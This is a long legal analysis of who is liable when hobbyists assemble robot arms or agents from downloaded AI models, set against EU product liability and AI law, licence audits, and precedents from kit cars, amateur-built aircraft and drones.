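- A non-profit organisation does not normally act commercially when it supplies free software, but it can.
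- Writing code for a project, or contributing to it, is not a supply at all. A user who sends LeRobot two bug fixes does not become liable for the program.

The Directive can apply to a supplier that gives its product away. Under Article 4(7), a business can supply a product commercially without charging for it, and recital 26 mentions products that a company gives away in a sponsoring campaign. American law has a similar rule. Heather Meeker, a specialist in software licensing, told IEEE Spectrum that someone who hands out free light bulbs in the street may be liable as a seller if the bulbs explode.

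The wording of Article 2(2) is flawed because it excludes software "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity. A company that sells a program written by volunteers could argue that the exclusion still applies, since the volunteers had no commercial purpose. Recital 14 weighs against this argument because it applies the Directive whenever someone supplies the software for a price. Kiefer notes that the scope of the exemption is under discussion.

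Under recital 14, uploading software to an open repository does not place it on the market unless the uploader acts commercially. The company that runs the repository could itself be liable under Article 8(4), which covers platforms where consumers make contracts with traders, but only if it presents the product so that an average consumer would think the platform, or a trader under its control, provides it. Even then, the platform can avoid liability by naming a responsible supplier within a month of the injured person's request. A repository that shows the uploader's name at the top of each model page will rarely be liable under Article 8(4).

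### Companies that give models away to sell something else

Many of the best free models come from companies that also make money from them. Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3 only on its own platform and released the trained parameters later in July. A hobbyist pays nothing for them, but the licence requires a business that sells access to the model to get a separate agreement before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in twelve months. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. Moonshot's terms have become more commercial. The licence for the earlier K2 model only added a requirement that very large products display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

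Moonshot could argue that it supplies hobbyists outside any commercial activity. It doesn't charge them or ask for their personal data, the two signs of commercial supply that recital 14 names. It could add that almost every capable free model comes from a company, so the exclusion would do little for innovation if it never applied to companies.

The arguments that Moonshot's release is a commercial activity seem stronger. The free file advertises the paid service, the licence reserves the resale market for Moonshot, and Article 4(7) expressly includes free supply. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of connected hardware and software, supports this reading. Legislators signed it on the same day as the Directive, and its recitals describe commercial activity in more detail, including an intention to make money from the software, for example by providing a platform through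 which the manufacturer sells other services. The AI Act has a comparable limit. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, publishers of free general-purpose models escape some of the Act's paperwork only if the licence allows use, modification and distribution without monetisation. Neither Act governs the Directive, but a judge interpreting "commercial activity" would probably start with them.

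LeRobot is a harder case. It is free and runs without an account, but Hugging Face sells hosting services and benefits when robot builders store their recordings and models on its site. If this benefit were enough, almost all free software from companies would fall within the Directive. A court might reasonably ask whether the program leads users to a particular paid product. Under that test, a control program that works equally well with any host has a better chance of exemption than one whose default settings send users to its publisher's paid service.

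### Businesses that build in free software

Under recital 15, a manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, although the volunteers who wrote it are not. The manufacturer has no recourse against them under the Directive, and the "as is" clause will usually defeat any other claim against them. If a firm sells ready-to-run robot arms with a volunteer's model inside, and the model steers an arm into someone's eye, the firm is liable for the whole €100,000. Seeed Studio is probably liable in the same way for defects in its own copy of LeRobot, even if Hugging Face turns out to be exempt.

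This gives the firm a reason to check what it builds in, and the Cyber Resilience Act makes some of the checking compulsory. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, though manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since September 2026. A manufacturer must:

- take due care that parts from others do not weaken the product's security, including free software that nobody supplied commercially;
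- keep a list of the software parts in the product, covering at least those it uses directly;
- fix security flaws for a support period that normally lasts at least five years;
- tell the maintainers of a free part about any flaw it finds there, and share its fix with them.

Due care can mean checking whether a part still receives security updates and whether public databases list known flaws in it. A breach of this duty can trigger the Directive's presumption of a defect, which can help an injured person. Suppose a firm sells a robot arm with an outdated free software library, and an intruder uses a well-known flaw in the library to swing the arm at a guest. The guest can point to the missing update and need not prove much more about the defect. But the Act deals with security, so it does not require the firm to test whether a model can tell a face from a cup.

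The Act also has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations that support free software over the long term without selling it. The foundation that took over OpenClaw may be one. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they do not face fines. Hobbyists who build for themselves have no duties under the Act, because they put nothing on the market.

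The result depends on who does the building. In the table, the model is defective and the rest of the arm is sound.

| Who published the model | A firm builds it into an arm and sells the arm | A hobbyist builds the arm at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A volunteer, outside any commercial activity | The firm is liable | Nobody is liable under the Directive |
| A company that gives it away to sell a related service | The firm is liable, and probably the company | Probably the company |
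| A company that charges for it | The firm and the company are liable | The company is liable |

In the top right case, there is no firm to compensate the guest for the volunteer's mistake. The guest can only bring a negligence claim under national law, against the hobbyist for using the model or against the volunteer for publishing it. The volunteer may live abroad and use only a screen name, and the guest cannot rely on the Directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions. Two exemptions combine to create this gap. Exempting volunteers is reasonable if a business checks their work before it reaches the public, and exempting private builders is reasonable if they use parts from businesses.

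A consumer who assembles an AI agent can narrow the liability gap by paying a company to host an open-source model instead of downloading it. The company supplies software commercially, so the consumer can sue the company if the agent malfunctions, even if someone else trained the model.

### Models that someone has changed

Hobbyists often download a modified copy of a model. One way to modify a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. This is much cheaper than training from scratch. Suppose someone fine-tunes the vendor's model on recordings of a stronger arm lifting heavy pans and uploads the result under a new name. The hobbyist in the example downloads that copy, and it makes the hobbyist's arm move too fast near the guest.

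Under Article 8(2), a person becomes the manufacturer of a modified product if they substantially modify it outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it on the market or put it into service commercially. Under Article 4(18), product safety rules determine whether a modification is substantial if they set a threshold. If they do not, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the hazard's nature or raises the risk. Recital 39 suggests that a change in the risk profile alone is enough, but Article 4(18) requires both conditions and takes precedence.

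The copy trained on heavy pans would probably meet both criteria if the vendor had assessed the model only for light objects. Even then, the uploader is liable under the Directive only if the upload was commercial. A start-up that publishes the copy to promote its own robot service becomes the manufacturer, while a student who uploads a weekend project does not. Nor does a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model for one robot arm at home, because they supply it to nobody. The General Product Safety Regulation, which recital 39 of the Directive names as a source of criteria, also excludes changes that consumers make for their own use, though it is debatable whether the Regulation covers a model file.

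The start-up can escape liability under Article 11(1)(g) if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This defence makes sense for a car with a new engine and old brakes, but it is much harder to apply to a neural network, because full fine-tuning changes almost every parameter a little. Training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, leaves the original file unchanged, but the adapter can still change how the model reacts to any scene. The start-up's best evidence would be a test in which the original model, given the same camera images, also produces movements that are too fast near a face.

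That test would also matter to the original vendor. If the fault was already in the original model, the vendor can still be liable, because the Directive does not release a manufacturer when somebody else modifies its product. If the fault came from the fine-tuning, the vendor can argue under Article 11(1)(c) that the defect arose later. Under Article 11(2)(d), the vendor cannot use this argument for substantial modifications within its control, which under Article 4(5) include modifications that it "authorises or consents to".

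This creates a problem for open models, because a licence like MIT's permits everyone to modify the software. On a literal reading, the vendor has authorised every change and is liable for all of them. That can hardly be right, because almost no change to an open model would then fall under Article 8(2), which deals with modifications outside the manufacturer's control. Permission to change a file without infringing copyright also differs from approval of a particular change. A vendor is in a weaker position if it publishes a guide to fine-tuning its model for a named arm and lists the results on its website. No court has yet decided what counts as authorisation in these cases.

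### The AI Act and the compute threshold

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act sets out when another business takes over the duties of a high-risk AI system's provider, roughly its manufacturer. A business becomes the provider if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, as when a company turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate and hand over the necessary information unless it had clearly ruled out the high-risk use. Article 25 is unlikely to matter for the hobbyist's arm, and the Act does not impose a deployer's duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

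Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a business that modifies a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats this test as the core of the guidance. As a rule of thumb, the test is met when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier does not know the original's training computation and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields.

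Almost no hobbyist will come near these thresholds. A graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second does about 2 × 10¹⁸ in five hours, about 1/18,000 of the lower threshold. According to the European Commission, a modifier above the threshold only has to document its own changes and the new training data.

Using the one-third rule to decide who is liable for an accident would be a mistake. The European Commission states that the guidelines apply only to the AI Act and are not binding even there. The amount of computation used to change a model is also a bad measure of the danger the change creates. Five hours of training on recordings with no people in them, for example, could make a model less likely to slow down near a face. Under the Directive, that change could be substantial even though it used a tiny fraction of the original computation.

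### Altered products in American law

American manufacturers have long had a defence called substantial alteration, which applies when someone changed the product after it left the manufacturer and the change caused the injury. In a leading New York case from 1980, *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine so that work could continue with the gate closed. A worker's hand went through the hole. The state's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable for the design, although the company had known how the factory used its machines.

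The same court limited the defence in 1998, in *Liriano v. Hobart*. A seventeen-year-old had lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer removed its guard. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about the dangers of foreseeable alterations even when the defence would defeat a design claim. In many other states, a foreseeable alteration does not defeat a design claim either.

The vendor of an open-weight model would find this defence hard to use in those states, because people choose such models partly to change them and many vendors publish fine-tuning instructions. In New York, the vendor would have a better defence against a design claim, but might still have to warn that fine-tuning on a few dozen recordings can make the model less careful around people. The guest would also have to show that the hobbyist would have followed such a warning.

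### How licence terms disappear

Each modified copy should carry the terms of the model it came from, but researchers have found that many do not. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced models on Hugging Face through their descendants and counted 162 types of licence. When the licence changed from one generation to the next, it tended to move from restrictive terms, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to more permissive ones. An uploader cannot grant rights that the original publisher kept, so the new label is often wrong.

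Licensing problems are worse at the next step, from the model to the program that uses it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined 362,424 links between models and programs that load them. In 35.5 per cent of the links, the program's licence conflicted with the model's. Special machine-learning licences often restrict certain uses, but only 0.4 per cent of the links from models with these licences led to a program under the same kind of licence.

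The 35.5 per cent conflict rate depends heavily on how one interprets the licences. It fell to 3.2 per cent with the compatibility table behind the European Commission's licensing tool. Most of the difference comes from the rule that a program must pass on a machine-learning licence's terms even if its own code is under another licence. The study also counts programs that only fetch a model by name. Their users download it from the publisher's page, where they can still see the original terms, so many of these conflicts may do little harm.

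Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) later checked, in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, whether models included the licence text itself, which contains the disclaimer. Of 4,077 models with an MIT, Apache or BSD label, 95.8 per cent did not. Where a model did include the full text and a copyright notice, only 121 of 2,104 links to programs preserved the notice. Large companies did no better. Only seven of 462 models and datasets from fifteen prominent organisations included both the full text and a copyright notice. The audit covers only models whose publishers name their training data, about 7 per cent of those on the site. It may also have missed text in unusual places, though not enough to change the overall result.

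The missing licence text makes no difference to the guest, whom the disclaimer never bound, but it could help a hobbyist who sues in the United States over lost files. The publisher would have to argue that the label "mit" was enough to incorporate a disclaimer the hobbyist never saw. A court might accept this, since anyone can look up the licence in seconds, but the publisher would have a stronger case if it had included the text.

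Restrictions on use can disappear in the same way. A vendor might forbid using its model on machines near people, but the hobbyist might download a copy whose uploader had replaced those terms with an MIT label. When the guest sues, the vendor will argue that it could not have foreseen the forbidden use. The guest can cite these audits, which show that a vendor should expect many users never to see its terms.

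## Kit cars and amateur-built aircraft

Hobbyists were building vehicles from other companies' parts long before anyone could download an AI model. Kit cars are nearly as old as the automobile, according to SEMA's *From the Hill* (2021), a column by a trade association for the specialist car-parts business. Some buyers start with loose parts, while others buy a rolling chassis without an engine or gearbox. Amateur aircraft builders work in much the same way. For both kinds of vehicle, regulators had to decide who counts as the maker, because someone has to vouch for the finished machine before it is driven or flown. Courts had to decide who pays after a crash, and they do not always choose the person regulators treat as the maker.

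### Who made a car that comes in pieces

In 1999 Ron Dawson asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, which rules would apply to a new kit car he planned to sell. He would supply every part except the engine and gearbox, whether loose, partly assembled or fully assembled. The buyer would install a used engine and gearbox and drive the car on public roads.

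NHTSA (1999) replied that Dawson could assemble the car up to the point of installing the engine and gearbox without becoming its manufacturer. The person who installed them, whether the buyer or a repair shop, would be the manufacturer and would have to make sure the car met every federal safety standard. If Dawson supplied the engine and gearbox with the kit, he would be the manufacturer, even if the buyer did all the assembly. The standards for new cars applied even if the engine was used.

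Dawson wrote again in May 1999. He had found a 1991 letter in which NHTSA defined a manufacturer as someone who assembles more than one vehicle, and he asked whether a buyer who finished a single car would count as one. In a reply dated June 2000, NHTSA said that the 1991 statement was wrong and that the assembler of one kit car is its manufacturer. A builder who drove a noncompliant car on a public road would break federal law. When Dawson asked whether the agency would enforce this against private builders, it answered that it would decide what to do if it learned of a case.

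The rule is clear but hard for an amateur to follow, because a crash test would destroy the only car they have built. In practice, much of the protection comes from standards for individual parts. NHTSA's first letter listed seven kinds of equipment with their own standards, including brake hoses, tyres, lights and seat belts. A kit seller may rely on the manufacturer's mark on such a part unless the manufacturer or NHTSA has found that the part fails the standard. A seller who imports substandard lights must buy them back or replace them at its own expense. By contrast, an AI model that a hobbyist downloads for a robot arm has no comparable mark.

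Commercial vehicles also pass through several companies, and the rules for them are similar. According to NTEA (2026), the American work-truck association, a new truck may go through several stages of manufacture, but every vehicle must eventually be certified as meeting the standards. However, a business normally does the last stage of a work truck and has the staff to check it.

NHTSA lawyer Joseph Levin wrote to a dealers' association that a kit car built on a used vehicle's chassis is itself a used vehicle (Levin (1977), in *FMVSR Interpretation*). A Washington statute on kit vehicles excludes any vehicle that a manufacturer assembled (Washington State Legislature, *Kit vehicles*). If "manufacturer" had its federal meaning there, the statute would exclude nearly every kit car, so the state must have meant someone other than the hobbyist.

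The engine-and-gearbox line also shaped what companies sold. *The Kit Car Industry In USA To Boom* (The Gentleman Racer, 2022) reports that many small carmakers sold their cars as incomplete kits because they had to meet the same federal standards as the largest companies. This regulation left the final and most consequential step of assembly to customers until a 2015 law eventually let small companies build up to 325 complete replica cars a year under lighter rules.

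### The duty to check a bought-in engine

A company that fits another company's engine has to consider how that engine works. In *Winward v. TVR Engineering*, decided by the English Court of Appeal in 1986, the sports-car maker TVR had used a Ford engine with a Weber carburettor, the device that mixes fuel with air. The carburettor had a design flaw that caused damage. TVR had relied on its supplier's reputation without looking for weaknesses, and the court held it liable in negligence.

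Sir Roualeyn Cumming-Bruce, one of the judges, said that the carmakers "were not insurers" and owed only reasonable care for the safety of the person driving the car. But they could not meet that duty by relying on the component's maker. Manufacturers must do more under the English case than under *MacPherson v. Buick*. An inspection would have revealed Buick's bad wheel, but every one of these carburettors had the same flaw, so TVR had to consider whether the design was safe in its car.

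A firm that sells ready-to-run robot arms is in TVR's position. If it installs a well-known model without testing how the arm behaves near people, the reputation of the model's vendor will not protect it from a negligence claim. A hobbyist also owes reasonable care, but courts expect less of a private person than of a carmaker. Few hobbyists could have found the flaw in the carburettor, and few could check a model for flaws except by watching what the arm does. Leaving the last step of assembly to an amateur therefore removes most of the checking that *Winward* requires.

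### The rule that the amateur must do most of the work

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an ordinary aircraft, but an amateur-built one can fly with an "experimental" certificate if amateurs fabricated and assembled the major portion of it solely for their own education or recreation. *Amateurs by the Hour* (Williams, *Minnesota Law Review*, 2019) explains that builders call this the 51 per cent rule and that it supports a large kit industry.

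AVweb's *Liability for Homebuilt Aircraft*, written by an aviation lawyer in 1999, describes how homebuilt aircraft are certified. The builder keeps a construction log with photographs and has knowledgeable people inspect the work during construction. An inspector, often a private expert acting for the FAA, examines the finished aircraft. The first certificate allows flights only within a limited area for a set number of hours. After that, the aircraft can fly more widely and carry passengers, though not for payment, and a cockpit notice must warn them that it does not meet the standards for ordinary aircraft.

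The FAA evaluates a kit only to decide whether someone who builds it will have done enough of the work for the aircraft to count as amateur-built, not to approve the kit as safe. Williams notes that many manufacturers design their kits with just under half of the work already done, so a builder who pays for much outside help breaks the rule. Some builders do so anyway. In *Wetherilt v. Moore*, a 2017 Arizona case that Williams discusses, the owner had certified an aircraft as amateur-built although a commercial "completion centre" had done all the assembly. The court condemned the false certificate, but the certificate had not caused the crash. The injured side's claim against the centre ended when the centre filed for bankruptcy.

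Amateur-built aircraft made up nearly 10 per cent of the US general aviation fleet (roughly all civil aviation apart from airlines) but had about 15 per cent of its accidents, according to *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), a study by the National Transportation Safety Board. The figures do not account for how many hours each group flew, or separate accidents caused by poor building from those caused by poor flying.

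### Why the regulator's manufacturer may not be the one who pays

According to the AVweb lawyer, a kit manufacturer can face product liability even when a certificate shows that the customer did most of the work, though some manufacturers have believed otherwise. The 51 per cent rule, which requires amateur builders to do most of the work, is meant to determine which aircraft may fly without design approval. Courts look at who introduced the defect, and a badly designed wing spar is defective whether the buyer did 40 or 60 per cent of the work. In most states, complying with FAA rules is useful evidence for the defence but does not rule out liability.

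After explaining to Dawson who counts as the manufacturer, NHTSA likewise warned him that both the assembler and the kit maker could be liable for a crash, and referred him to a local lawyer.

Deciding who certifies a machine separately from who is liable for it has a practical reason. A regulator needs one person to sign a certificate before the machine is used, and a simple test is enough to identify that person. A court divides a loss after the event, when it may know which part broke. If courts used the regulators' test, a passenger injured by a faulty steering rack would have to sue the neighbour who installed the engine.

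As with a robot arm, the kit maker faces strict liability and the amateur builder is normally liable only for negligence, but lawyers writing for builders disagree about whether this changes when the builder sells the aircraft. *Liability Exposure for Homebuilders* (2026), published by the aircraft builders' magazine Kitplanes, warns that the builder may then face strict liability. *Parting Out Liability* (Barbera and Ramsey, 2000) concludes that strict liability should not apply to someone who is not in the business of selling aircraft, but that a court might apply it to a person who sold several or built one in order to sell it. This view better fits the Restatement, which limits strict liability to commercial sellers. Barbera and Ramsey also reject the popular precaution of taking the aircraft partly apart before the sale, which can cost a third of the price and still leaves the builder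 liable for careless work.

### Assembler, tinkerer and modifier

The AVweb article sorts builders by how closely they follow the kit maker's design, and the kit maker's liability shrinks as the builder departs from it. The same scale works for a robot arm:

| Builder | With an aircraft | With a robot arm | Kit maker's liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assembler | Follows the plans and uses the kit's parts unaltered | Follows the seller's guide, with the program and model it names | Strict liability for defects in the design, parts or instructions |
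| Tinkerer | Departs from the plans in places | Fits a stronger shoulder motor | None for a defect that comes from the change, but still strict liability for its own defects |
| Heavy modifier | Changes the design, materials and assembly methods | Redesigns the arm and writes new control software | Perhaps none, if the finished machine no longer matches its design |

According to General Aviation News (2019), which drew on the federal investigation, the builder of a kit aircraft found that the metal rod connecting the fuel selector's handle to its valve did not fit properly. He replaced it with a thinner rod that had not come with the kit. The replacement worked in early tests but failed in flight in May 2017, so he could not switch tanks and the engine lost power. A passenger hurt in such an accident would have a good negligence claim against the builder and probably none against the kit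 maker.

The boundaries are less firm than they appear in the table, because in many states a manufacturer can still be liable after a foreseeable alteration. If many builders found that the specified rod did not fit, the kit maker could expect them to improvise replacements, and the poor fit might itself be a design defect.

An amateur who picks an engine or propeller that the plans do not specify may take on a designer's responsibility for that choice, even if each part is sound. Most people who build AI systems would make a similar choice at some point. A hobbyist who follows a kit guide exactly is an assembler until they swap the recommended model for one that scored better on a website. Someone who connects an agent program to a model of their own choosing has no plan for the whole system to depart from, but on the aviation lawyers' reasoning, they have designed the combination.

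Bringing in a professional does not always restore strict liability. James Worman was assembling a three-wheeled motorcycle in Ohio when an axle broke. He took it to Hart's Machine Services, whose owner said that welding would weaken the axle and he needed a new one. Hart's had another man make it. In May 2011 the new axle snapped on the road. Worman later died of his injuries, and his wife was seriously hurt.

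Court News Ohio's *Damages Award of $2.76 Million for Trike Crash Supported by Evidence* reports that the trial court threw out the product liability claims because it held that the custom axle was not a "product" under Ohio's statute and that neither Hart's nor the axle's maker was a manufacturer or supplier. The jury's award survived on appeal in 2016 because Hart's had breached implied warranties. Hart's knew what the axle was for and that the couple depended on its expertise. The axle's maker turned out to be bankrupt.

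The warranty would help some people who assemble AI systems. A shop that asks what a customer wants the arm to do and then sells them a model for it is similar to Hart's. But a publisher gives no advice and makes no sale when a customer finds and downloads its model on their own.

### Frost, the RV-10 and John Denver

Few disputes over amateur-built aircraft have reached a judgment. AVweb describes *Frost v. Rotary Air Force Marketing* as perhaps the first case over a death in a home-built aircraft to end in a verdict. A man died flying a gyroplane, an aircraft with an unpowered rotor and a propeller for thrust, that he had built from a Canadian company's kit. His widow sued the company in a federal court in Ohio, alleging that structural defects had made the gyroplane break up in flight.

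The company blamed a known hazard of gyroplanes, in which the pilot's own corrections make the aircraft rock more and more violently. Evidence at trial indicated that a trained pilot should have been able to recover. The builder had some experience but no pilot's certificate, and the company had made him agree in the sales contract to get the required training before flying. After a two-week trial, the jury unanimously found for the company, and nobody appealed.

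Van's Aircraft, a large American kit maker, had a harder case because the claims came from passengers. In May 2014 an experienced builder took off from Toledo, Oregon, in a Van's RV-10. The engine lost power and the aircraft came down in a paper mill's car park, killing the builder and his four-year-old step-granddaughter and severely injuring the girl's mother. Investigators concluded that a bead of silicone sealant had blocked the fuel line at a flow sensor the builder had fitted two or three weeks before. About a year earlier, a mechanic friend had seen silicone in the engine compartment and told him it was bad practice.

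The family sued for $35 million. According to AVweb's *Van's Lawsuit Seen As Attack On Kit Industry*, they claimed that Van's created an unreasonable expectation that people without skill or training could build a safe aircraft. They also sued the maker of the flow sensor, arguing that the design needed a bypass so a blockage could not stop the fuel. Van's president answered that it was up to the builder to use good judgement.

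The plaintiffs accepted that the builder had assembled the fuel system wrongly, but argued that Van's manual did not give "ordinary consumers" enough detail. AVweb's *Vans Aircraft Lawsuit Dismissed* notes that the manual told builders to use a sealing paste on these fittings and not to use Teflon tape, but the quoted passage did not mention silicone. Van's later said in a statement published by Kitplanes that the case had been dismissed and had no merit, without mentioning that the parties had settled first. The settlement terms are not public, so it is unclear whether Van's would have lost, but the case shows that a kit maker with a careful manual can still face an expensive suit.

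Of the three crashes, the one that killed the singer John Denver in October 1997 is closest to a self-assembled AI system, because a change made by the builder harmed someone who had not built the machine. Denver's aircraft was a Long-EZ, built from plans by the designer Burt Rutan. The plans called for the handle that switches fuel tanks to be between the pilot's legs. The builder put it behind the pilot's left shoulder, apparently to avoid running fuel lines into the cockpit. AskTog, a website on interface design, describes his intentions as good. The change required neither FAA approval nor a warning notice. An FAA inspector certified the aircraft in 1987, the builder sold it in 1994, and the next owner sold it to Denver two weeks before the crash.

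NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* reconstructs what probably happened. The fuel selector handle was unmarked and its positions followed no obvious order. Denver had trouble reaching it on the ground, even after he and a technician tried to lengthen it with locking pliers. He had arranged for someone to move it while he was away on tour. He turned down an offer of fuel. When the engine lost power in flight, he had to let go of the control stick, loosen his harness and twist left to reach the handle. When investigators tried this in another Long-EZ, the pilot's right foot naturally pressed the rudder pedal, which tips the aircraft to the right. Denver's aircraft banked sharply right and fell into the sea.

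The board put the crash down mainly to Denver's actions, with the builder's placement of the handle as a contributing factor. Denver's heirs instead sued Gould Electronics and a supplier of parts for home-made aircraft, alleging that the fuel valve was faulty, according to Reuters. The AVweb lawyer had expected any suit to concern the builder's work. The heirs may have had evidence about the valve, which was stiff to turn, but companies are also more likely than a private builder to be able to pay. The defendants settled on undisclosed terms, according to TV Guide's *Denver Suit Settled*.

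In the Denver and RV-10 cases, federal investigators recovered the wreckage and worked out which part had failed and who had installed it. In Denver's case, they also ran another engine with the selector valve set as they had found it. A guest hurt by a robot arm at a dinner table will have no such investigation.

### Kit makers without insurance

Often the kit maker could not have paid a judgment anyway. According to AVweb, kit manufacturers had always "gone bare", or sold without product liability insurance. Many owned little more than plans and parts. A lawyer working for a share of the winnings had no reason to spend years on a case if the judgment could not be collected. Strict liability therefore gave kit makers less reason to be careful than it seemed to. A kit maker with $50,000 in assets risks only $50,000, even if its mistake causes a passenger $1 million in harm.

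The AVweb lawyer expected more litigation as kit makers grew richer and as the Experimental Aircraft Association, the builders' main organisation, tried to arrange insurance for the kit makers at Lloyd's of London. Builders could already buy insurance, but it covered owning and flying the aircraft and normally excluded liability for mistakes in building it. It was also unclear whether builders could rely on the 1994 federal law that limits claims over older small aircraft.

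The market for builders' insurance has since matured. Kitplanes reports that insuring an amateur-built aircraft costs 20 to 50 per cent more than insuring a comparable factory-built one, and that liability cover above $1 million can be hard to get. Insurers ask about training, prefer proven designs and want photographs of the construction. This gives builders a reason to follow the plans, even though most states don't require them to buy cover.

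Insurers can cover amateur-built aircraft because each aircraft is on a public register, each design has an accident record, and a builder has a lot to lose by flying uninsured. Robot arms and personal agents have no register and almost no accident history, so an insurer asked to cover a home-built arm running a recently downloaded model would have to guess the risk.

### Whether the model is the engine

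If a model counts as the engine of a self-assembled AI system because it drives the other parts, NHTSA's test could settle who manufactured the system. A seller that ships a robot arm with a model would be the manufacturer of the whole system, even if the customer assembles it. If the seller leaves out the model, whoever installs one would be the manufacturer. Applying this test requires only a packing list, whereas the European consent test requires a court to interpret the seller's advertising, and section 5 in the United States requires an argument over how much the seller took part in the design.

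Kit car companies avoided being treated as carmakers by leaving out the engine, and their history suggests that robot companies would do the same with the model. A robot company could leave the model off the disk and print a download link in the manual at almost no cost. Although the European consent test is harder to apply, sellers would find it much harder to avoid, because it would still cover a seller that presented the linked model as part of its robot arm.

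Power also seems the wrong thing to compare. A robot arm's motors supply its power and come with the kit, while the model decides where the arm goes, as a pilot does in an aircraft. This changes how the old cases apply. The company won in *Frost* largely because the pilot was untrained, and investigators blamed Denver's handling of the plane before anything else. In a robot arm, a product that some company trained and released does the pilot's job, so a kit maker that blames the model is only blaming another supplier.

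The analogy is weaker still for a model that runs on its vendor's computers, as with most personal agents. Ford could not alter the engine in a TVR after selling it, but the vendor of a hosted model can replace the model overnight. If installing the engine makes someone the manufacturer, then replacing the model makes the vendor one. The vendor can also refuse dangerous commands or shut the service down, so it has far more power to prevent an accident than an engine maker had. The analogy works best for a downloaded model that never changes, which is much more like a second-hand engine.

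Amateur aircraft builders work on a plane for a long time, keep a log, have others inspect it and fly it alone before taking passengers, whereas a person can set up an agent in half an hour by copying commands. Under NHTSA's rule, that person would be the manufacturer. It was difficult to claim that Van's had encouraged "ordinary consumers" to build something beyond their skill, because its customer was experienced and had received a warning. The claim would be stronger against a company that advertises its agent or robot arm to beginners.

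The FAA's test period would carry over to robots better than the engine rule. An aircraft must fly for a set number of hours in a restricted area before it carries passengers, so faults such as a badly placed fuel handle can show up while only the builder is at risk. Inspectors could not enforce a test period in people's homes, but a robot's control program could, by limiting the arm to low force for its first twenty hours of use and restarting the count whenever the hobbyist installed a different AI model.

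## Drones: ready-to-assemble kits and the liability of the operator

Hobbyists build drones much as they build robot arms, by buying a frame, motors and a flight controller (the small computer that keeps the drone level) and installing a flight program. Drone law assigns responsibility in two ways. A kit rule treats the seller of a complete kit as the maker of the finished drone, even though the buyer assembles it. An operator rule makes the person who runs the drone pay for the harm it does, regardless of who built it or what went wrong.

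### Complete kits and privately built drones

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) sets the safety requirements for drones sold in the EU. A drone is privately built if someone assembled or manufactured it for their own use, unless they assembled it from parts that a manufacturer supplied as a single ready-to-assemble kit. A hobbyist who assembles a frame, motors and flight controller bought from three shops has therefore built a drone privately, but one who buys the same parts as a single ready-to-assemble kit has not, even if the assembly takes just as long.

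The seller of a ready-to-assemble kit has the same duties as a company that sells finished drones. For a drone meant for the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior permission, the seller must show that the design meets the requirements for one of seven classes. It must attach a CE mark and a serial number, supply clear instructions, and keep the technical file for ten years. If the drones do not comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall them.

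Nobody has a manufacturer's duties under the EU drone Regulation for a privately built drone, because a manufacturer must market the product under its own name and the builder does not. The engine-and-gearbox test for kit cars makes amateurs responsible for certifying a car they cannot crash-test. EU drone law instead lets amateurs fly uncertified drones but restricts where.

Those restrictions come from a companion law, Regulation (EU) 2019/947. According to EASA's *Does my drone fall under the 'open' category?*, a page from the EU's aviation safety agency, a privately built drone can fly in the open category only under one of two subcategories:

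- A1, if it weighs less than 250 grams with everything it carries and its top speed is below 19 metres a second;
- A3, if it weighs less than 25 kilograms.

A drone in subcategory A1 can fly almost anywhere except over crowds. In A3, according to DFS, Germany's air navigation service, the pilot must pass an online exam and stay at least 150 metres away from people and from populated, recreational and industrial areas. A2 lets certain factory-made drones fly fairly close to people, but private builders cannot use it.

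A home-built drone may fly near people only if it weighs less than 250 grams and flies slower than 19 metres a second. At those limits it carries about 45 joules, roughly the energy of a one-litre bottle of water that has fallen four and a half metres.

Sellers might avoid the kit rule by selling the radio or flight controller separately, because the definition does not specify how much can be missing before a set of parts stops being a complete kit. But a buyer who wants to fly a one-kilogram drone near people needs one with a class label, which privately built drones do not have. The flight limits therefore give some sellers a commercial reason to accept the duties of a manufacturer, whereas kit-car companies had no such reason to include the engine.

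### Remote identification in the United States

American law draws a similar line in its rules on remote identification, the radio signal with which a drone broadcasts its identity and position. FAA's *Part 89—Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) defines a home-built drone as one that an individual built solely for education or recreation. FAA's *14 CFR 89.501* (2021) exempts these drones from the requirements for designing and producing drones with remote identification.

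The purpose of building a drone matters more under American law than under EU law. If a farmer builds a drone from separate parts to inspect crops, it is privately built under EU law because it is for the farmer's own use. It is not home-built under the American definition, because the farmer did not build it solely for education or recreation.

The American definition also doesn't mention kits. Unlike the 51 per cent rule for amateur-built aircraft that carry people, it doesn't require the builder to do most of the work. Someone who assembles a complete kit for fun has arguably built a drone for recreation, which would exempt the kit seller from the production rules. The FAA could answer that the seller produced the drone and the buyer only put it together.

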